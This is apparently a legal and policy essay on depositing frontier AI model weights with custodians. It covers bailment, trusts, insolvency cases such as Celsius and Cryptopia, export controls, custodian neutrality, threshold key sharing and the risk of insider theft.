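The parties could also rely on a confidentiality contract, in which the developer keeps its trade secret and the custodian promises not to use, copy or disclose it. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the developer can also sue an outsider who acquires the secret knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly. This covers a secretly kept duplicate, which conversion does not. But the protection lasts only while the weights are secret and the developer takes reasonable measures to keep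 them so. If the weights appear on a public website, the developer loses the trade secret but can still claim damages from the custodian.

The remaining possibility is a custody statute, such as the one Wyoming has had since 2019 (section 34-29-104 of its code). A bank that opts into it holds customers' digital assets under a bailment, and must keep them strictly segregated if the customer chooses that arrangement. The bank may not pledge or lend them for its own purposes, and they do not count as its assets or deposit liabilities. The Wyoming legislature thus allowed a bank to be the bailee of something intangible, a change that the English judges thought only Parliament could make to English law.

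Its definition of a digital asset fits weights poorly, though, because it covers a representation of economic, proprietary or access rights in computer-readable form. A token that entitles its holder to a share of a fund represents a right, but a file of weights is itself the valuable thing and represents no such right. A legislature could include weights by adding a sentence, which would probably be better than waiting for a judge to stretch the present wording.

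England could reach a similar result without a statute. According to a summary by the Crypto Council for Innovation (2023), the Law Commission's 2023 report considered an arrangement in which a custodian has a "control-based" interest in crypto-tokens while the customer keeps a superior title. This would work like a bailment, but only for things that count as property.

### If the custodian fails

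Courts have rarely had to decide what happens to model weights when a custodian becomes insolvent, but they have decided this for cryptocurrency, which is also intangible.

Celsius, an American crypto lender, filed for bankruptcy in July 2022. Its Earn program had about 600,000 accounts holding coins worth about $4.2 billion, and it paid customers weekly rewards for keeping coins there. Many customers thought they still owned the coins. In January 2023, Judge Martin Glenn ruled that the coins belonged to Celsius because the terms of use, which customers had accepted with a click, gave the company "all right and title" to them and let it pledge, sell or lend them as it liked. The customers were therefore unsecured creditors. The case resembles *Marine Bank v. Fulton Bank*, and the rewards are comparable to the interest that counted against the depositors in Owosso.

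Celsius also had a Custody program, whose terms left title with the customer. The month before the Earn ruling, the same judge let some Custody customers withdraw their coins. Others had to wait because they had moved their coins from Earn shortly before the bankruptcy, and the estate might be able to reverse those transfers. A developer that discovers a flaw in its custody agreement should therefore correct it while the custodian is financially healthy.

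In a New Zealand case, a company's conduct mattered more than the wording of its terms. Thieves took about NZ$30 million in coins from the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptopia in January 2019, and the company went into liquidation that May with coins worth about NZ$170 million. Its customers and its ordinary creditors both claimed them. In *Ruscoe v Cryptopia* (2020), Justice Gendall held that the coins were property and that Cryptopia held them on trust, with a separate trust for each type of coin. Cryptopia had added trust language to its terms only in August 2018, but he found that the trusts already existed by then, because the company had never treated customers' coins as its own to trade with and its internal ledger recorded how many each customer had.

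The Earn decision depended on the wording of the terms. Customers had signed away their title, so careful segregation would not have saved them. Cryptopia's early terms did not mention a trust, but keeping customers' coins apart from the company's business helped to prove one. The exchange had not kept one customer's coins apart from another's. This did not defeat the trusts, but it meant that everyone who held a given coin shared in any shortage of it.

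Two aspects of the New Zealand case are less encouraging for developers. Justice Gendall distinguished coins from mere information because people create coins to trade them, not to record knowledge. A liquidator who wanted to keep a set of weights would cite that passage to argue that they are mere information. The customers also waited until December 2024 for the first large return of coins, more than four years after they had won. Bitcoin had risen in value by then, but a frontier model would have been obsolete.

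Accountants struggled with the same uncertainty. A bank leaves specially deposited gold off its balance sheet. But in March 2022, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said in Staff Accounting Bulletin 121 that a company safeguarding customers' crypto had to record a liability equal to the coins' market value, with a matching asset. One reason was that it was uncertain whether customers would get their coins back if the company failed. Banks objected strongly because their capital requirements depend on the size of their balance sheets, so the rule made holding customers' coins expensive. Congress voted to overturn the bulletin in 2024, but President Biden vetoed the resolution. The staff withdrew the bulletin in January 2025 through Bulletin 122, and a custodian now records a liability only when a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount.

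The bulletins did not determine who owned the coins, and they covered only assets on blockchains and similar ledgers, not model weights. But a similar accounting rule for weights could limit who can afford to be a custodian. If regulators applied the logic of Bulletin 121, a small non-profit that held one frontier model might have to report a liability of billions of dollars.

Unlike the customers of Celsius or Cryptopia, a developer normally has its own copy, so it mainly needs the failed custodian's copy to disappear. If the custodian stores the weights on the same servers as its other business and the receiver auctions those servers, the developer might have an excellent legal claim against the buyer, but the buyer would still have the weights. For weights, segregation should therefore mean separate machines and separate keys, so that on the day the custodian fails, someone can unplug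 the machines and either return them to the developer or wipe them.

If the custodian also has a license to run the model, its creditors may hope to sell that license. However, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), American courts have held that a bankrupt company may be unable to transfer a non-exclusive license of intellectual property without the owner's consent. In some federal circuits, including Delaware's, the company may also be unable to keep the license. A developer that doesn't want to depend on these rulings can write the license to end when the custodian stops performing its duties.

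### If the developer fails

When a developer goes bankrupt in the United States, virtually everything it owns goes into an estate for the benefit of its creditors. This includes weights in a special deposit, because the developer still owns them, and whoever runs the estate can demand them back from the custodian. The same ownership that protects the weights from the custodian's creditors therefore makes them available to the developer's creditors, and a beneficiary whose only claim is the special deposit gets nothing.

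A case now before a Delaware court shows where weights in a bankruptcy estate could go. Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It asked for permission to sell or license its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Disney had already hired 66 of its 86 employees. *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Disney would pay $20 million for a license to code and patents, while the finished models stayed in the estate, available to other buyers. If nobody took them, the app would probably close.

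On November 16, Smirks and Pangs signed a contract to buy Character.ai's app, brand and models for $10 million, and other bidders then pushed up the price. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai puts Smirks and Pangs' winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. The judge is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

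In the November contract, Character Technologies made several commitments about users' consent, age checks and dealings with regulators. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) explains that these lapse when the sale closes. The contract also calls for a court order that imposes only the obligations the buyer has accepted. The commitments concerned users' data, but a promise to preserve old models would be in the same position. If Character Technologies had promised to keep its retired models forever, Smirks and Pangs could probably have bought and deleted them.

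The people who run an insolvent estate have a duty to raise money for its creditors, and a model is likely to fetch less if a library or a group of hospitals has a right to a copy. They will therefore look for weaknesses in that right.

Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code is a licensee's best defense against losing its rights when the licensor goes bankrupt. It goes back to a dispute over a metal-coating process that Lubrizol had licensed from Richmond Metal Finishers, which later went bankrupt. A bankrupt company may reject burdensome contracts, which normally leaves the other side with a claim for damages. Richmond rejected the license, and in 1985 a federal appeals court held that Lubrizol could no longer use the process. The ruling alarmed technology companies, and in 1988 Congress added section 365(n).

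Under this section, if the estate rejects a license, the licensee can choose to keep its rights for as long as the contract would have lasted, provided it keeps paying royalties. It also keeps its rights under any supplementary agreement. If that agreement lets the licensee collect the technology from a third party, in practice an escrow agent, the estate may not interfere.

Software customers have used escrow in this way since the 1980s. *Software Escrow* (Ryan and Sweet, 2024) describes an arrangement in which a software company deposits its source code and the agent checks it on arrival. Ryan and Sweet recommend escrow, but they work for an escrow company. They think it can also cover AI models if the deposit includes the underlying data as well as the code. The customer needs both escrow, which gives it somewhere to collect the file, and section 365(n), which stops the estate from canceling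 its right to use the file.

The section protects weights only if they are "intellectual property" as the Code defines it. Morgan Lewis points out that the definition includes trade secrets and copyright works only to the extent that other law protects them, and that purely AI-generated material may have no copyright. The copyright status of weights is also uncertain, because an automated process produces them. A beneficiary is safer relying on trade secrecy, which clearly covers most closed models.

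It also needs a license. A hospital that pays to send questions to a model on the developer's servers has bought a service and may have no license for section 365(n) to preserve. The section preserves rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy, so a license that comes into existence only when the developer fails is risky. Lawyers usually avoid this risk by having the developer grant the license at signing and postponing its use until a release condition occurs.

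The condition needs similar care. Ryan and Sweet list the vendor's bankruptcy among the usual conditions, but American courts often refuse to enforce a clause that changes a company's contractual rights merely because it has filed for bankruptcy. A condition such as failure to provide the service for a set number of days is safer, because it would apply equally to a solvent developer.

Even a well-drafted license may not survive a bankruptcy sale unless the beneficiary objects. In 2003, a federal appeals court held in *Precision Industries v. Qualitech* that a sale free and clear of other interests had ended the rights of a tenant who did not object in time. However, a New Jersey bankruptcy judge held in *In re Crumbs Bake Shop* (2014) that such a sale does not end a licensee's rights under section 365(n) without the licensee's consent. Because the law is unsettled, a beneficiary should watch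 the court's docket and object promptly. In the Character Technologies case, people had two weeks to object after the court approved the bidding procedures on November 4.

Section 365(n) also does not require the estate to repair, update or run anything. A hospital that exercised its rights would receive the model as it stood and have to find people to operate it. In Character.AI's case, three-quarters of the staff had gone to Disney by the time the models came up for sale.

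A trust could protect the beneficiaries more firmly. If the developer, while still solvent, transferred a copy of the weights and a right to run it to a trustee, the trustee would continue to hold both for the beneficiaries, and only what the developer had kept would go into the bankruptcy estate. But a court can undo a transfer that an insolvent company made for less than fair value in the two years before its bankruptcy, or in the previous four years under many state laws. The hospitals should therefore pay a realistic price and set up the trust early. A lender that already has a security interest in all the developer's assets should also consent in writing, because its claim may otherwise come first.

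The forms compare as follows.

| Form | If the custodian fails | If the developer fails | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailment of a sealed drive | The developer reclaims the drive | The drive goes to the developer's estate | It protects the drive better than its contents and is useless for running the model |
| Trust | The weights stay out of the custodian's estate | The beneficiaries keep what the trustee holds, if the transfer was early and for fair value | The developer has to give up title to something |
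| Contract with trade-secret duties | The developer keeps its secret, but may recover little for broken promises | The beneficiary may keep a license under section 365(n) | A leak ends the secret |
| Custody statute such as Wyoming's | The deposit is not the bank's property | The deposit goes to the developer's estate | Present definitions probably exclude weights |

For most purposes, a combination of bailment, contract and license seems best. A developer could place a sealed drive with the custodian as bailee, add a contract with secrecy duties to cover the contents, and grant the beneficiary a license from the first day. All three rely on well-established law. A trust is worth the extra trouble when the beneficiary must be able to outlast the developer, as with a library of retired models.

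### What the agreement should contain

Most of the clauses follow from how earlier depositors lost. The agreement should begin by stating that title to the drive and all rights in the weights stay with the developer, or with the trustee if there is one. It should also require the custodian to keep the deposit on separate equipment. The custodian also needs to accept the following terms.

- It may not use the weights. This includes running the model, testing it, training another model on its answers and studying the file, except as the agreement expressly allows. The custodian should earn a fee for storage and nothing from the model, since a custodian that profits from a deposit begins to look like its owner.
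- It may not copy the weights. A blanket ban would also forbid backups, and loading a model into a computer's memory makes a copy, so the agreement should list the copies that the custodian may make and where it may keep them. Every copy should be subject to the same terms, with a duty to delete it when the deposit ends.
- It has no lien. Under English law, a banker's general lien does not extend to property that a customer leaves for safe custody, but a custodian may have a separate lien as bailee, and American warehouses have one by statute for their storage charges. Datateam escaped a lien because its supplier held only data. A developer that deposits a physical drive loses that defense, so it should obtain an express waiver and let the custodian sue for its fees like anyone else.
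- It may not pledge, lend or sell the deposit, or let its own lenders take security over it. Celsius's terms allowed all of this. The custodian should also tell its lenders in writing that the deposit is not its property, so that they cannot later say they relied on it.
- If it becomes insolvent or stops performing, it must immediately hand the deposit to a named successor or destroy it, whichever the developer has chosen in advance. A bankruptcy court might delay this, which is another reason to base the duty on missed performance as well as on insolvency.

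The standard of care is harder to write. A paid bailee ordinarily owes the care that a sensible person would take of similar goods, but there is no settled practice yet for frontier weights. The agreement should therefore specify a security standard and who will audit compliance with it. It should also cover the burden of proof. When a warehouse cannot return a customer's goods, it usually has to show that it was not careless. But if someone steals a copy of the weights, the custodian can still return the original, so the developer would have to prove where the leak occurred. A fairer clause would require the custodian to keep access records that it cannot alter and to explain any gaps in them.

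The developer will want unlimited liability for a leak, and no custodian will agree to it. A model may be worth more than the custodian's entire business, so liability for its full value could bankrupt the custodian and leave the developer only partly paid. The developer would recover more in practice under a lower, insured limit. It could reserve unlimited liability for deliberate misuse, where the purpose is to deter the custodian rather than to collect the money.

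## Choosing a custodian and the country it answers to

A custody agreement binds the developer and the custodian, but not the government of the country where the custodian operates. A ministry there could forbid the return of the weights, and a judge could order the custodian to hand them to someone else. Choosing a custodian therefore also means choosing which country, or countries, will have this power over the weights.

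A custodian's neutrality depends on whose pressure it has to resist. A hospital wants a custodian that the developer cannot influence, while an allied state worries more about the developer's government. Useful questions include who pays the custodian, whether it competes with the developer or regulates it, whether its staff can handle a frontier model, how much it could pay after a leak, and which courts and ministries can give it orders. The last question is the hardest to settle in advance, as a long dispute over gold in London illustrates.

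### Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England

The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank. Nobody disputes that the central bank owns the gold, but the Bank of England has not released it since early 2019, because two rival boards have claimed to act on the owner's behalf.

Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in Venezuela's presidential election of May 2018, which the British government considered deeply flawed. On February 4, 2019, Britain recognized the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president. Each man had his own board for Venezuela's central bank. In *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that British courts must accept their government's statement about who is a foreign country's head of state, a rule called the one voice principle. The courts could not treat Maduro as president for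 any purpose. They also would not question Guaidó's appointments unless they later found that they could give effect to Venezuelan court rulings annulling those appointments.

Britain stopped recognizing Guaidó in January 2023, after Venezuela's opposition-led National Assembly abolished the interim presidency. Maduro's board argued that the one voice principle no longer helped its rival. Claypoole, Devendra and Taylor explain in *What Venezuelan Gold Fight Means For UK One Voice Doctrine* (2023) that the Court of Appeal rejected this argument that June because Britain had recognized Guaidó when he made the appointments. English courts therefore still could not give effect to the Venezuelan rulings.

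American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. In August, after two weeks of US-brokered talks, the government and the opposition agreed to seek the gold together and spend it on rebuilding after June's earthquakes, according to Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (2026). A month later, they were reportedly close to a deal to move it to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Bank of England replied that it could not act until a court decided who had authority over the account, according to *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

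By December 8, both sides had told the English court that they accepted the board in Caracas as the only legitimate authority over the gold, according to Europa Press' *Gobierno y oposición pactan que el Banco Central de Venezuela disponga del* (2026). The same day, La República's *Ministro británico afirma que el oro de Venezuela depositado en el Banco* (2026) reported Britain's position that the release depended solely on a court decision. The gold has not moved despite the agreement.

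The Bank of England acted as a careful bailee should, since a custodian that delivers to the wrong party may have to pay the right one. A boardroom fight at a developer could cause the same deadlock. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within five days. If two groups of directors had claimed control for months, a custodian of the company's weights would probably have waited for a Delaware court to rule.

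A custody agreement can reduce this risk by naming the people who may give instructions and a tribunal that will quickly settle any dispute over their authority. It should also specify what the custodian may do until the dispute is settled. For example, it could let the custodian keep running a model for hospitals but not release its weights. These terms would help less if the depositor were a state, because a court might still have to follow its own government's view of who represents that state.

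### Sealed boxes in Svalbard

Norway owns the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which keeps duplicates of the world's seed collections in Arctic permafrost. The Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* compares the vault to a safety deposit box, because only the institution that deposited a box may withdraw and open it. Gene banks pay nothing for storage, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Purpose operations and organisation*.

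The standard contract, the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement between the Depositor and the Royal Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture* (2021), is close to a special deposit. The seeds stay in sealed envelopes inside sealed boxes, and the deposit does not affect anyone's property rights. The ministry may release the seeds only to the depositor, its successor in title or someone the depositor chooses. A depositor can withdraw any box at any time by written notice, and the ministry then has up to a year to return it.

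The first withdrawal came in September 2015. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) had kept its main gene bank in Syria, where war had disrupted its work. Between 2008 and 2014, ICARDA had sent 116,476 seed samples to Svalbard, about 80 percent of the collection it held in trust in Syria. The ministry's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault returns seeds to Syrian Gene Bank* (2015) reports that Norway returned 128 crates, with about 38,000 samples, for planting in Lebanon and Morocco. ICARDA withdrew the rest in stages, finishing in September 2019.

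ICARDA had to move its work to other countries, but nobody doubted that it was still ICARDA, so the vault's operators had no reason to ask a court who could give instructions about the boxes. Norway also had no reason to keep the boxes. A government that wanted its own frontier model might be a less reliable custodian of weights.

Other terms of the contract would worry an AI developer. If the ministry damages the seeds through negligence, it owes only the cost of packing and shipping new samples. It may end a deposit on a year's notice if Norwegian policy toward the vault changes. Depositors must also obtain Norwegian export clearance to get their seeds back. They can accept these terms because the contract normally requires them to keep a duplicate elsewhere, and because stolen seeds could do little harm. Similar terms might suit the encrypted weights of a retired model, but a current frontier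 model would need much better protection against a leak.

### Reactor fuel in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the raw material for reactor fuel, at a metals plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The reserve can hold 90 tonnes and is a last resort for countries whose ordinary supply fails. Donors including the United States, the European Union and a non-profit backed by Warren Buffett gave about $150 million for it. The first delivery arrived in October 2019.

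The agency's board fixed the release criteria in December 2010, almost nine years before the reserve held any uranium. To qualify, a country must have lost its supply to a disruption and be unable to buy fuel on the market or from another state. It must also have an agreement that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under inspection. The agency must have found no diversion of nuclear material in its latest report on the country, and its board must not be considering any problem with the country's inspections. The agency's director general decides whether a request meets the criteria. The buyer pays the market price in advance so that the agency can refill the reserve.

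Because the criteria were set in advance, a country can find out today whether it would qualify, and suppliers cannot invent new objections during a crisis. But the criterion about inspections still allows political objections, because the board is made up of governments and any of them can raise a problem. No country used the reserve in its first five years, so nobody knows how well the criteria would work in a serious dispute.

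The fuel bank differs from a special deposit because the IAEA owns the uranium, so no depositor can demand it back and no donor's government can withdraw it after a change of policy. Kazakhstan provides the building and has agreed by treaty to let the material leave. The agency also negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China because Kazakhstan is landlocked.

For weights, the equivalent would be an agency that owned a copy of a model and a permanent right to run it. Allied states would much prefer this to a deposit that the developer or Washington could recall. Developers would probably ask for a very high price. Unlike uranium, which a reactor uses up, a released copy of the weights would last indefinitely, so the agency should sell use of the model without handing over the weights.

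### Sending weights abroad under American law

Under American export law, sending a technical file out of the country is an export, and so is showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States. A developer that deposits readable weights with a custodian in Oslo is exporting them, even if it still owns them and expects them back.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. This removed the main standing obstacle to a deposit in a friendly country, though sanctions and restrictions on certain buyers and on military and weapons-related uses still applied.

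The department can also require a license for a particular export by writing to a single company, without making a general rule. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took this form, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes. Sending a custodian the whole file is almost certainly an export, though it is debatable whether letting a user type questions into a hosted model is one. American developers can therefore often deposit closed weights in an allied country without a license, but the department could start requiring one at short notice.

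Under the export regulations, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody outside the exchange can decrypt it. This exemption does not apply if the owner deliberately stores it in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If weights count as technology or software, as the abandoned rule assumed, a developer could probably keep an encrypted copy in Norway without a license. However, anyone who hands over a key knowing that it will reveal controlled technology needs the same permission as they would to hand over the technology itself.

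For a foreign beneficiary, this delays the export until release, when the American government may be least willing to allow it. The parties could apply at the start for a license covering the deposit, the key and any later release to named beneficiaries. This would help, but the department can suspend or revoke a license without notice. The rules also apply to the weights once they are abroad. If a custodian in Norway later sent them to a hospital in Germany, American law would treat this as a re-export, which might need separate permission.

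However, revoking a license would not bring the weights back. If the file and the key were already in Norway, the US government would have to persuade or threaten the custodian, and perhaps the Norwegian government too. That could work if the custodian had American customers or bank accounts, but it would be slower and more public than sending a letter to a company in San Francisco. The host country could also restrict the weights' return to the United States, as Norway could with seeds.

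### Orders to disclose or withhold

A foreign vault does not protect a deposit from American courts if the company that runs it does business in the United States. In the early 1980s, a grand jury in Florida wanted records from a Cayman Islands branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami. The bank objected that Cayman secrecy law restricted what it could hand over. In 1984, a federal appeals court upheld fines of $25,000 a day, totaling $1.825 million.

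Congress wrote a similar principle into the CLOUD Act of 2018. A company that is subject to American jurisdiction and provides computer storage to the public must produce data under its control in response to a valid order, wherever the data are. The Act could apply to an online escrow vault but probably not to an offline drive in a safe, though an ordinary subpoena or search warrant might still cover the drive.

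A custodian that has never had the key can surrender only encrypted data, which is the best protection against such orders. The authorities would then look for whoever has the key. In Britain, for example, police and intelligence agencies can obtain permission to demand a key from anyone who holds it, and refusing is a crime.

Governments can block the return of a deposit even if they don't want it for themselves. In 2022, Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves, and most of the assets frozen in the European Union were at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. Russia kept its claim, but Euroclear could not pay it. Sanctions could freeze a deposit of weights in the same way if a government blacklisted the developer or the beneficiary.

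A court order in a private lawsuit could also prevent a custodian from deleting a dangerous model on the agreed date. In May 2025, a federal court in New York issued a similar order requiring OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The agreement cannot require the custodian to break the law, but it should require the custodian to report such demands to the developer whenever the law allows, contest those that seem invalid, and hand over no more than the order requires.

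### The candidates

Several companies already sell escrow for AI systems, though their own descriptions show only what they offer, not how well it works. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) describes a deposit that covers a model's weights, its training settings, and notes on the data and hardware. The developer usually pays the setup cost of £750 to £1,250, and the customer usually pays the annual fee of £1,400 to £1,850, so that the protection continues if the developer runs short of money. Technical checks cost extra.

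EscrowTech's *Technology Escrow Services* describes storage at two sites, one of them a vault in a canyon near Salt Lake City. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* lists prices from $599 a month for one application, plus $499 for setup. From $1,799, Codekeeper will also keep a failed provider's rented computers running for an agreed period while the customer recovers the system, which is closer to what a hospital needs than a stored file.

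But Codekeeper tells customers that they cannot deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider. A hospital that rents a frontier model can deposit its own instructions, settings and software, and any customized version it owns. If the provider fails, the hospital will have to rebuild its system around another model. The agreement would protect the model itself only if the frontier developer joined as depositor, and none of the three companies names a developer that has done so.

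These agents also appear to price their services for smaller risks. Codekeeper's basic service costs $7,188 a year, which could not pay for guards, specialist staff and insurance for a model worth billions. The company copies deposits to its vault every day. This suits software that changes daily, but the weights of a finished model rarely change, and a permanent connection to the vault would give thieves another way in. A commercial agent could build a stronger service for frontier developers, but one very large client might then provide most of its income and become harder to refuse.

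Banks and trust companies have the longest experience of safekeeping, and the larger ones could pay much more compensation after a leak. But they would have to hire people who understand AI models. Some also lend to developers or help them raise money, so the department that holds the weights should not be involved in that business. Cloud companies have the machines and the staff, and some already run frontier models for their developers. But few outsiders would call Amazon, Google and Microsoft neutral, because they build competing models and have invested in other developers.

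Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, already has staff who test frontier models. Such an institute has little commercial interest in a model, but ministers can give it orders, and the same government may regulate the developer or want the model for its armed forces. A developer might reasonably fear that inspectors would learn more from a deposit than the developer had agreed to show them. Public bodies also often limit their liability, as the Norwegian ministry does.

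An international body would be harder for any one country to command, and treaties usually protect its property and archives from seizure. Its legal immunity may also prevent a developer from suing it after a leak, and an immune custodian can still make bad decisions. In March 1939, days after Germany occupied Prague, the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland received an order to transfer about 23 tonnes of Czechoslovak gold to the German central bank. Czech officials had signed the order under duress, but the bank carried it out, and the Bank of England moved the gold between accounts as instructed.

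The remaining option is to divide control among holders in several countries. Under threshold sharing, each holder has a share of the key, and a set number of them must combine their shares to use it. If there are five holders and any three can act, a government that wants the weights needs three shares, and one that wants to block a release must stop three holders. If any two can act, seizing the weights takes only two shares, but blocking a release means stopping four holders. If four must act, seizing the weights takes four shares, but blocking a release means stopping only two holders. In general, when *k* of *n* holders must act, a government needs *k* shares to obtain the weights and must stop *n* − *k* + 1 holders to block a release.

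The calculation assumes that the holders' governments act independently. Five countries that all depend on the United States for defense might act as one if Washington pressed them hard enough. Divided control also makes it harder to establish who is liable for a leak and more expensive to carry out an urgent release.

| Candidate | Who pays | Conflict with the developer | Technical staff | Compensation after a leak | Who can command it |
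|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial escrow agent | Developer and customers | Small, unless one client dominates its income | Experienced with ordinary software | Up to a contractual limit | Courts and agencies where it does business |
| Bank or trust company | Depositor or beneficiaries | It may lend to or advise the developer | Would need to hire | Better, if its capital or insurance is large | Courts, bank supervisors and sanctions offices |
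| Government institute | Taxpayers | Its government may regulate the developer or want the model | Strong in a few countries | Often limited by law or contract | Its own ministers |
| International body | Member states | Some members may be rivals of the developer's country | Would need to hire | Immunity may block a claim | Its members acting together |
| Holders in several countries | A fund or the parties | Varies by holder | Each can be small if it holds only a share of the key | Fault may be hard to prove | No single country, if their governments are independent |

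### Which neutrality each purpose needs

A retired model needs a custodian that will last and has no use for the model. A national library could do this well, as could a vault like Norway's in a country without a frontier AI industry. The custodian's funding should outlast the developer, so an endowment paid at the start would be safer than an annual fee.

Customers in the developer's own country mainly need a custodian that is independent of the developer. A commercial agent or trust company could serve them if they pay the recurring fees and the custodian can run the model or hire someone who can. Foreign courts and ministries matter less for these customers, so keeping everything in one country would be simplest.

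Allied states need independence from the developer's government, which is harder to get because American law applies to American weights wherever they go. The most promising combination seems to be an export license obtained in advance, release criteria as specific as the fuel bank's, and holders in several allied countries, only a few of whom would be needed to release the weights. Blocking a release would then require pressure on most of the holders. Washington might refuse the license, but the allies would at least learn this before they came to depend on the model.

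The custodian of a dangerous model must be able to refuse both the developer and any government that might want to use it. This favors dividing control into shares held by several parties and requiring most of them to agree to a release. If four of five must agree, any two can prevent a release. The developer should pay all the fees in advance, since a custodian that needs next year's payment is in a weak position to refuse. A government might have the best guards, but it should not hold enough shares to open the deposit alone, especially if the model has military value.

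Rival states need a custodian that neither controls, but they do not both have to like it. Each state could appoint two of four holders, and testing the deposited model would require approval from three of them. Any three would include at least one appointee from each side, so neither state could run a test alone. Either state could block a test, but refusing would give the other good reason for suspicion.

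## Keeping the deposited weights secret

An employee could steal the weights even from a custodian that no government can command. Two American courts, seventy years apart, reached opposite results on whether a bank must pay when one of its officers steals a special deposit.

### Thieves inside the bank

The earlier case is *Foster v. President of the Essex Bank*, decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in 1821. A customer had left gold coins at the bank in a locked chest, and his agent kept the key. The cashier listed the bags of coins and signed a note that read "Left at Essex Bank for safe keeping." The agent sometimes came to look into the vault, though he apparently never counted the coins. The cashier and the chief clerk stole them, and the customer's executors sued the bank.

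Chief Justice Parker held that the bank owed nothing. Because it had stored the chest for free, it was liable only for gross negligence, which he judged by comparing its care of the chest with its care of its own property. The bank had kept the chest in the vault beside its own coin, and the officers had robbed the bank as well. Parker also held that the bank was not responsible for its officers' theft. An employer is liable for what its staff do in the course of their work, but the bank had no right to open the chest without the owner's orders, so he reasoned that officers who opened it to steal were not doing the bank's work.

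On this reasoning, a developer's precautions can hurt its own claim, because the more strictly an agreement forbids the custodian from touching the weights, the more easily the custodian can argue that an engineer who copied them was acting for himself. The developer can prevent this argument with an express term that makes the custodian liable for theft by its staff and contractors, whether or not they were allowed to access the weights.

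The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in the later case, *Preston v. Prather* (1891). In July 1880, the partners of a Missouri bank paid $13,005 for government bonds and left them with their Chicago bankers as a special deposit. Ker, the Chicago bank's assistant cashier, stole the bonds and fled in January 1883. About a year earlier, his superior had learned that someone at the bank was speculating on the Chicago Board of Trade and had confronted Ker, who admitted to a few transactions and said he had stopped. Two months before Ker fled, the bankers received an anonymous letter repeating the warning. They then examined their own books and securities but not the special deposits.

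Justice Field called this gross negligence. Like Parker, he began from the rule that an unpaid bailee is liable only for gross negligence. But he defined it as failing to take the care that the property needs in its situation. He thought that customers of a bank with vaults and guards expect protection "from burglars outside and from thieves within", and expect the bank to check their property when it has grounds for suspicion and to remove unfit staff. He mentioned *Foster* as an example of how far courts had once gone in excusing bailees.

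The Chicago bankers would also have lost under a stricter rule. The Missouri partners had let the bonds serve as security for loans, so both sides benefited from the deposit, and the bankers owed the care that a prudent owner takes of similar property. A custodian that charges a fee for holding weights would owe that care from the first day. The care required would also rise with the weights' value and depend on who might want them.

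Field's duty to investigate is harder to carry out for a file, because copying it leaves the original in place. If the Chicago bankers had checked for the bonds after the anonymous letter, they might have found them missing. A custodian that suspected an engineer of copying the weights would have to examine its records of who had opened the file and what data had left the building. Field also discussed *Cutting v. Marlor*, a New York case in which a bank's president habitually took securities, used them in his own business and returned most of them when someone asked for them, whereas an employee who copies weights has nothing to return.

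### After a leak

The Missouri partners recovered what their bonds had been worth when Ker stole them, so they could buy other government bonds and be roughly where they had started. If a developer's weights are stolen, money cannot make them secret again. A court could compensate the developer for lost sales, if anyone could estimate them and the custodian could pay, but the thief would still have a copy of the model, even if the custodian returned the original file intact.

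Some of the harm would also fall on people outside the agreement. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of a model's safeguards are part of the weights, and that researchers have removed such safeguards with fairly little further training while keeping the model's abilities. A thief could do the same and pass the altered model on. A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses a model on its servers, but it has no such control over a stolen copy.

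Having to pay compensation still gives a custodian a reason to be careful, but the terms of a deposit matter most before a theft, when they determine how many places a thief could target and what the thief would find at each.

### The risk that a deposit adds

Suppose that a thief has a 2 percent chance of stealing the weights from any given site in a year, and that what happens at one site does not affect the others. The figure is only illustrative, since nobody has good statistics on thefts of frontier models. A developer that keeps the weights to itself faces a 2 percent risk. If it gives a second full copy to a custodian, the weights stay secret only if both sites do, and the risk is

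1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96 percent.

A deposit of this kind nearly doubles the risk that the weights will leak. The custodian can keep the increase much smaller by holding only encrypted weights, with the key divided by threshold sharing among three holders, any two of whom can together decrypt the file.

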